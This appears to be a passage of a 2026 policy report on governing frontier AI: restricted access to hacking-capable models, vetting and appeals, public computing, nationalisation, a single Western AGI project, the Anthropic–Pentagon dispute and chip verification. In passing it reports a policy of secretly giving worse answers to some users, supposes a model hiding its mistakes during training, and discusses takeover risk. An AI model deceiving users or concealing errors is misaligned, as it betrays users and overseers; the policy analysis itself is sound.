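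Such a programme would address dependence on China but could increase the danger of misuse, because an American model is just as easy to alter. Congress could reduce this danger by giving public computing power only to developers that test altered versions of their models, as OpenAI did, and filter dangerous biological information from their training data. A developer that refused could still use its own money to build and publish a model, unless the law required every developer to run the tests.

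None of this would stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. The framework that Z.AI helped to write already treats biological threats as one of its "red lines". The framework is voluntary, but China and the United States could start from that agreement if they wanted a rule binding developers in both countries.

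## Can access be limited to some users, and who should choose them?

A developer can share a model without publishing its weights. It can keep the weights on its own computers and approve each user, or let everyone use the model but reserve its most dangerous abilities for people it trusts. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted models that were good at hacking. They wanted to give people who defend computer systems a head start over attackers, so they had to decide who counted as a defender.

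### How restricted access works

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the general method ten months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. People use an AI system through a service the developer runs, instead of receiving a copy. The developer has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services would be best for this because they give the developer more control than software running on a user's own machine.

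The current programmes set different limits for different users. If a customer asks for code that breaks into a browser, a separate program called a classifier may block the request, or the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. For an approved user, the developer can switch off the classifier or provide a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of hacking and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to users it has vetted.

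OpenAI uses both methods. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models answered requests involving advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with the classifiers removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, answered 95%. Removing the classifiers made little difference because the model still refused almost all of these requests. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

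### Anthropic's partners and applicants

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that could use it to secure their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

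On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose these organisations because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access too, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

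A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model. Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June because of the government's export order, and later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

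Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
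| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attacking systems with their owners' permission, to test them | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Authorised attacks on those systems | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms that apply for Red Team Access need evidence of expertise, such as a professional accreditation or credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. The US government helps review applications for the top tier.

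Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days, but its rules don't mention any appeal to anyone outside the company. It can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI and Google

In April, OpenAI expanded its programme for security workers from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to the news site TestingCatalog. Many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions for defensive work, while Daybreak Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who look for flaws and test whether they can exploit them. OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations.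 It checks their identity, monitors what they do, and requires legal declarations about their work, but it describes no way to appeal.

OpenAI was more selective with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to Daybreak Blue. It didn't explain in the announcement how it chose the testers. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so customers can lose some abilities without having applied for anything. OpenAI described no way to contest that judgement.

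In July, Google restricted a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) said this would give defenders a head start. But Google published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, went first to members of Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes them as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted the organisations, allowed only approved teams to use the model, and barred them from sharing or reselling access. There is no known appeal process. Being a Google Cloud customer seems a poor reason for an organisation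 to qualify, since a bank that rents its servers from Amazon has just as much need to defend itself.

Developers and paying subscribers got Argon two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The Fairwind members' head start was only two weeks if these users got the same hacking abilities, but it may have lasted longer if Google kept stronger safeguards on the public version.

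### How much time does the delay buy?

A head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model without restrictions. If open-weight models match a closed model's hacking ability after four to seven months, the head start from Mythos Preview would have ended between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Zhipu's model reportedly matched it after about five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

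Organisations that got access later had less time.

| When defenders got access to a Mythos model | Time left with a four-month lag | With a five-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners, 7 April | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| About 150 more organisations, 2 June | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Applicants, from 6 October | None | None | 1 month |

Applicants in October would therefore have had a month at most. They could already have used Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's programme. Access was still useful because the newest Mythos model by then was better than the one announced in April. But if a developer takes six months to decide whom to trust, those users may lose most of the time it meant to give them.

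Admitting everyone on the first day would have defeated the purpose, because some applicants would have been criminals. Even honest users add risk, since attackers can steal their passwords. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by requiring stronger login security and limiting the number of users in the higher tiers. The best approach is probably to write the criteria and prepare the checks before the model is ready, so that vetting doesn't use up the head start.

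### Can defenders repair their systems in time?

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Engineers have to confirm that the flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write and test a patch (a correction to the code), and get users to install it. Anthropic says these steps are now the bottleneck. By June, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. A team that could confirm and repair ten a week would need 20 weeks to get through 200, which is longer than four months.

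The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned in a briefing that security teams would "likely be overwhelmed" by the coming patches and attacks, according to the software vendor CloudEagle.

Users also install patches slowly. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. After a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and had still not fixed 8% after a year.

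Suppose engineers take two weeks to confirm a flaw and the software's maker takes 90 days to release a patch. Security researchers often give makers 90 days before they publish a flaw. If half of users have installed the patch after another 55 days, the whole process has taken

14 + 90 + 55 = 159 days,

or just over five months. With a four-month lag, attackers would get a comparable model about 16 days after the patch came out, when most users were still exposed. With a seven-month lag, they would get it about 106 days after the patch, and well over half of users would probably be safe.

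A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had developed a way to exploit. Hackers leaked the agency's method in April. The WannaCry attack used it in May, 59 days after the patch came out, and disrupted British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. AI models that can turn known flaws into working attacks will make delays in installing patches more dangerous.

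Some repairs are much faster. The makers of OpenBSD and two other programs had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in April. A browser maker can update most of its users' software automatically within days. But a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service to update it, and the scanner's maker may have stopped supporting it years ago. Four to seven months is probably enough to protect most browsers and phones, but too short for much of the older equipment in hospitals and factories.

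More money for repairs would help. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, though partners can also use the model to write patches. In August, Anthropic announced grants for patching open-source software and building repair tools that other projects can reuse, according to SecurityWeek. But money can't do much for a hospital that must wait for a device maker to supply a fix.

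### Who is left out?

The main objection to restricted access is that it lets private companies decide who can defend themselves. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, calls this a "permissioned frontier" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people attack computers or make biological weapons, but argues that a few companies shouldn't decide who works with the best models and what research they can do.

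Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after critics objected in June 2026, but he complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

Developers have a reasonable interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. A rival that wants to secure its own software is a different case, because an attack would also harm its customers. Anthropic doesn't appear to exclude rivals in general, since it invited Google and Microsoft to join Glasswing. But Google owns part of Anthropic, and the announcement left more than 40 participants unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic treats competitors that don't own a stake in it.

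Companies may also favour customers who bring in money. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security services as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Large customers often protect many people, so choosing them isn't proof of favouritism, but favouritism would be easier to detect if companies published their reasons for choosing customers.

Outside researchers have a similar problem. Konwinski says universities essentially can't use state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. Anthropic's cyber programme accepts independent researchers in its lowest tier, but it only relaxes safeguards on security work and doesn't let them examine the weights.

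Poorer and smaller countries are also at a disadvantage. The June expansion covered more than 15 of the world's almost 200 countries. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people, so in most countries even an attack on the whole national power grid couldn't directly affect as many people as Anthropic estimated for most of its new partners. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, whether someone might divert the technology, and whether a government could force the applicant to share access. These are sensible concerns, but they could exclude a hospital because of its country's government.

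Those countries still benefit when Glasswing partners fix software used worldwide. A patched version of Linux protects a server in Malawi as well as one in California, once someone installs it. But Glasswing does little for tax software that a local firm wrote for one government.

The June export order also shut out foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials provided only verbal evidence of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor flaws. If the company's account is accurate, a government that controls access can be just as opaque as a company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported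 frustration with the suspension across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

### How could the choice be fairer?

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish their criteria. Anthropic's current rules are fairly detailed, so a testing firm can see what evidence it needs before it applies. OpenAI and Google could do the same. Developers could also give each refused applicant a written reason and publish the number of refusals by country, type of organisation and size. Outsiders could then question a developer that rejected most qualified small firms or direct competitors.

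In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Graham Helton likens Anthropic's checks to the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who holds each account. But the law requires banks' checks and public regulators supervise them, whereas AI developers write their own. Some banks have responded to the threat of penalties by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as firms that send money to poorer countries. Similarly, if a law made AI developers liable for everything approved users did, they might reject any applicant who was difficult to check.

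An independent body could hear appeals, see confidential evidence, and order a developer to reconsider or admit an applicant. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation bringing together companies and governments might be the best long-term home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

An appeals body would have to work quickly, because a three-month appeal would use up three-quarters of a four-month head start. It could decide ordinary cases within ten days, and applicants could use a lower tier of access in the meantime. It should also be independent of intelligence agencies, because they exploit unrepaired software flaws for spying and may prefer some foreign systems to stay vulnerable.

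A public body would probably be too slow if it made every initial decision, since thousands of people may apply. It would be better for developers to decide first under published rules, with a quick independent appeal. The government could still block access in an emergency, but it should have to give reasons that a court can review. Anthropic also wants any such power to follow a transparent process set out in law, and criticised the June order for lacking one.

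*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, argues that people are wrong to think they must choose between a few powerful laboratories and the unrestricted release of dangerous models. Society already has arrangements between secrecy and full publication, such as patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. Similarly, companies develop medicines, but regulators and outside experts help decide whether the drugs are safe.

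Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions that do frontier research in the public interest. Trusted researchers could get secure "white-box" access to examine a model's inner workings. For example, they might run experiments on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Public rules would govern who gets access, what they can study and when a developer can revoke access. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that existing outside evaluations don't go far enough because the laboratories still make most of these decisions and control how much of the results becomes public.

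Their case for independent rules is convincing. A researcher who can lose access after publishing an embarrassing result isn't fully independent, even if the developer never makes a threat. How to pay for the institutions is less clear. Asawa and Gonzalez want permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists, pointing out that some frontier laboratories began with similar public aims but added profit-making companies when they needed more money. But industry funding could bring back the conflicts of interest they hope to avoid. Giving more people access to a model's inner workings would also create more opportunities for theft. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that one essay can't settle the design.

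### Could public computing provide another route?

Konwinski proposes a "research commons" with public and philanthropic funding, where scientists from different institutions could share computing power and advanced models. They could then work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

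Some public computing already exists. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives researchers computing time, data and models. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

These resources are useful but small by frontier standards. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the whole machine would provide about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take

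10^26 ÷ (2.2 × 10^18) ≈ 4.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or almost a year and a half, with nobody else using the machine. It could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two months. Researchers could therefore use it to test and modify existing models, or to train smaller ones, but a frontier commons would need much more computing power.

Public money could also help defenders who don't qualify for access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's behalf if the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or corrected code. A national cybersecurity agency could offer the same service free to small hospitals, water companies and poorer countries. They would get the repairs without getting a tool for attacks, but they would have to trust the agency with a list of their weaknesses. Most small organisations would find this more useful than direct access, because they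 don't have the staff to use a hacking model safely.

A commons could make researchers less dependent on private companies, but dangerous abilities would still need restricting. If the commons trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos, its directors would also have to decide who could use the model.

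## Should governments own or direct the most capable AI?

A public research commons would leave the frontier companies in charge of their own models. Governments could go further and direct those companies, buy them, or build the most capable AI themselves, alone or with other countries.

### Who could stop a training run?

Suppose a developer is halfway through a 100-day training run when its engineers notice that the model has started hiding its mistakes. Some of them want to stop the run, and their chances of succeeding depend on who controls the project.

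| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms under law | The company | Its chief executive or board; officials only where a statute or a court lets them |
| Executive direction without ownership | The company | Formally the company, but officials can press it by withholding contracts or licences |
| A nationalised company or single national project | The state, or a contractor working for it | The head of government or the project's director; the legislature, by cutting off money |
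| An international body | The member states, or a joint project they own | Its governing board, if the country where the computers are cooperates |

In the United States, the law mostly leaves the decision to halt a dangerous training run to the company. California could seek a fine from a large developer that broke a published promise to stop, but no American statute in force specifically empowers an official to halt a run. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, which would define how developers report incidents. Under private control, there would still be no outsider who learns of the danger during training and has the authority to act on it.

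### Should the public own the companies?

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a handful of oligarchs shouldn't control it while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He points out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% but still works there. The public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman sees either possibility as a reason not to trust the people in charge.

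Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block the release of any model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He unfairly reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, when the ordinary laws on negligence and homicide would still apply below that threshold. His point about trust is stronger, because outsiders depend on what the developers choose to tell them.

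If AI is like a nuclear weapon, public ownership has a precedent. The US government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos, but hires contractors to run them. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a company's engineers could keep their jobs while the government held the weights and decided which models to train.

Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" forms such as buying shares or taking part of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes. Thierer rejects all of these because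 they assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas a government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would use general regulation to deal with AI's risks and broad taxes to deal with the wealth it creates.

His argument is persuasive for commercial products, since nobody knows in advance which programming tool or medical assistant people will find useful, and officials would probably guess badly. It is a weaker reply to Ackerman, because someone who thinks the next model could kill millions may welcome slower innovation.

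The two forms of ownership also differ more than Thierer allows. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without getting a seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI company wouldn't let officials stop a training run, but it would give the government a financial interest in releasing the model. A half share might bring control, but Görgen reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. Half of that company alone would cost over $1 trillion at that valuation.

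A US president probably couldn't seize an AI developer by decree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could nationalise AI companies by law, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate their owners fairly.

The biggest weakness of public ownership is that it lacks an independent regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, promoted nuclear technology and later also regulated the safety of civilian reactors. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and Congress split it up in 1974. An agency that owned the leading AI company would have the same conflict of interest, because its inspectors would report on a project their own government wanted to succeed.

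### One national project or several?

Nationalisation could leave several public or part-public developers competing. A more radical plan would merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the United States and its allies used a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

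A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to skip safety tests. Merging the Western companies into a single project would leave it with no Western rival to fear, although teams inside it might still compete. But rivals also examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible, and the government can restrain a race between companies by regulating it. A merger might therefore reduce racing by less than one would expect.

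Merging American AI companies into one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If the United States is seven months ahead, it can in principle spend up to seven months on extra tests before China draws level. Pooling all the companies' chips might extend that lead to ten months. But China could respond by merging its own developers and regain the three months, or try harder to steal the weights. The merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

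**Security of the weights.** One project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it could get the best protection the government has. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. If five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If a single project had a 20% chance of being breached, it would be less secure than any one company, but a breach would still be less likely than with five companies that could each be breached. To match the single project, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance to about 4%. Forethought thinks the government could help them do this by providing security or requiring it. It adds that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and that a very large one might have as many employees and buildings to protect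 as the separate companies did.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would worsen the risk of abuse of power. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project wouldn't have this incentive and could keep its best system for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in a model. The project would also work closely with the president, combining two centres of power that might otherwise have restrained each other.

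The best guess of Forethought's researchers is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it could concentrate power, but they call the question very unclear. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, and their conclusion may depend heavily on that figure. Suppose that centralising would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, centralising would lower it by only two points, less than the five points of added dictatorship risk. If it is 50%, the figure Paul Christiano gives for a fast and careless approach, centralising would lower it by ten points, which outweighs the added five. Someone who shares Christiano's fears could therefore accept everything Forethought says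 about power and still want a single project, provided it would be more careful.

Forethought doubts some people's view that AI projects will inevitably merge because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A leader could still pull far ahead if AI sped up its research, but Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one.

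Forethought would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a merger. A single project could be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and be required to share models close to its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several developers could remain, but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. The second design seems better. If the single project stopped sharing its models, no other developer could replace them, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore whoever had required it to share. It would also have no competitor with comparable AI to test its models and contradict its claims.

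### Direction without ownership

A government can also influence companies it doesn't own. American officials can offer or withhold contracts, require export licences, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise orders needed for national defence. Congress didn't create any of these powers to decide whether an AI model is safe.

In June 2026, the Trump administration used both voluntary and compulsory methods. Trump's executive order covered voluntary testing before release, while an export licence requirement led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency's decisions, so a company subject to them has less protection in court than one that loses, say, a broadcasting licence.

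The administration may also be stopping releases less openly. ARI says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but names no model when it makes this claim. The licence requirement is the best-documented case of something similar, and it affected models already in use. ARI also campaigns for a legal power to stop releases, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the present system is. The claim could still be true, because a developer that wants federal contracts may agree to wait after a phone call from an official, leaving no order to publish or for a judge to review. Until officials or companies disclose such cases, ARI's claim remains a plausible allegation.

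President Trump has put a group of officials in charge of coordinating policy on advanced AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the creation of the group, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, five days after the White House Accord. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

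The Force will advise the government rather than regulate AI. Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should have, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Under its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, the group must also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. Trump hasn't said what powers the Force will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as risk models did in finance.

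A president can't give a task force authority over private companies that Congress hasn't granted, but its leaders have powers in their own jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for deceiving customers, and the Defense Department can decide whose models it buys. If the four leaders coordinate, a developer that refuses an informal request from one of them may worry about what the others will do. Michael had already helped apply that kind of pressure to Anthropic.

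### Who sets the terms when the state is a customer?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding that they should.

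In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic's technology was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

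Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Dario Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The department had a serious argument. Unlike Anthropic's executives, the president, who commands the armed forces, is elected. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time to request them. An army can hardly wait for a supplier's approval during an operation.

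But the court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits by technical means. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department therefore had practical control over its copy of Claude, which Anthropic could restrict only by contract. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

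On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. One of the two statutes concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court held that this didn't describe Anthropic. It added that the statute gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

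A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of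 War*.

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost every large developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The department would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the courts may not examine such findings closely. When the same appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it gave more weight to the department's judgement during a military conflict than to one company's financial losses.

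For now, a supplier can reject the government's terms, and the government can reject the supplier's terms and keep its products out of military systems. The courts haven't decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to drop its restrictions, because Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use it.

Anthropic's refusal caused the department relatively little difficulty, because many other vendors, according to Hegseth, had never raised such concerns. If every supplier had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, build its own model or try to force suppliers to drop them. A single national project would have no outside supplier that could refuse, and any limits would depend on officials, soldiers and the law.

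The missing check is therefore a law from Congress that specifies which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons are forbidden. Such a law would bind the department no matter which company the department bought from. Without one, a contractor's terms protect the public only until the department finds a less scrupulous company.

### What could an international body verify?

A national law can't bind other countries' developers, and many governments have no frontier developer to regulate or own. Görgen complains that most of the world was absent from the meetings where American officials and companies decided who would have authority over these models.

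In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that could give more countries a role. The title compares AI with nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Institution | What it would verify or control | Main methods |
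|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | That companies in the country aren't carrying out unsafe, insecure or secret frontier training | Risk assessments, security standards, usage reports, tests before release |
| International AI Agency | That each member country's regulation meets common safeguards | Shared evaluations, monitoring, data centre inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Where the most advanced chips are, and that they go only to countries with certified regulation | Chip registry, random audits, features built into chips |
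| US-led allied partnership | Frontier training itself, which governments and companies would carry out together | A pilot project, then larger investments that absorb the remaining projects |

Domestic regulation would get stricter in stages. At first, a company would only have to notify its government before training a frontier model. Later, it might have to submit a structured argument that the training run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does, and eventually wait for approval. Regulators could also require independent tests and approval before a model is released. The international agency would check that countries were enforcing such rules, and countries that failed to do so would lose access to advanced chips.

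Chips are easier to monitor than software because few companies make them. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods under international nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training also needs a great many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes

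10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, to a hidden data centre. If inspectors choose 150 chips at random from the registry and ask to see them, the chance that all 150 are where they should be is

0.971^150 ≈ 1.2%.

The inspectors would therefore detect the diversion almost 99% of the time. They would usually miss a theft of 100 chips, but those chips would need about 80 years to complete the same run.

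This check works only for registered chips, and it doesn't show what the chips are doing. A company could leave them all in place and use them for a training run it hadn't declared. Belfield's usage reports address this. An auditor could send randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge that an idle chip can answer in time but a busy one can't. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use without seeing what it was working on. A data centre that claimed to be idle but kept failing the challenge would warrant an inspection. Distinguishing training from ordinary work for customers would be harder, because both keep chips busy.

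The case for all four institutions depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computation. Belfield admits that the institutions would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

The allied partnership goes furthest, because it would replace private frontier projects instead of inspecting them. Belfield thinks it could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than a project run by one country or a technology company. Several governments would have to cooperate to misuse its models, which gives some protection against misuse by a single president. But it would also be the single Western project that Forethought fears, led by the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored governments building AGI together, but Forethought describes most of that work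 as part of a line of research it doesn't currently plan to continue.

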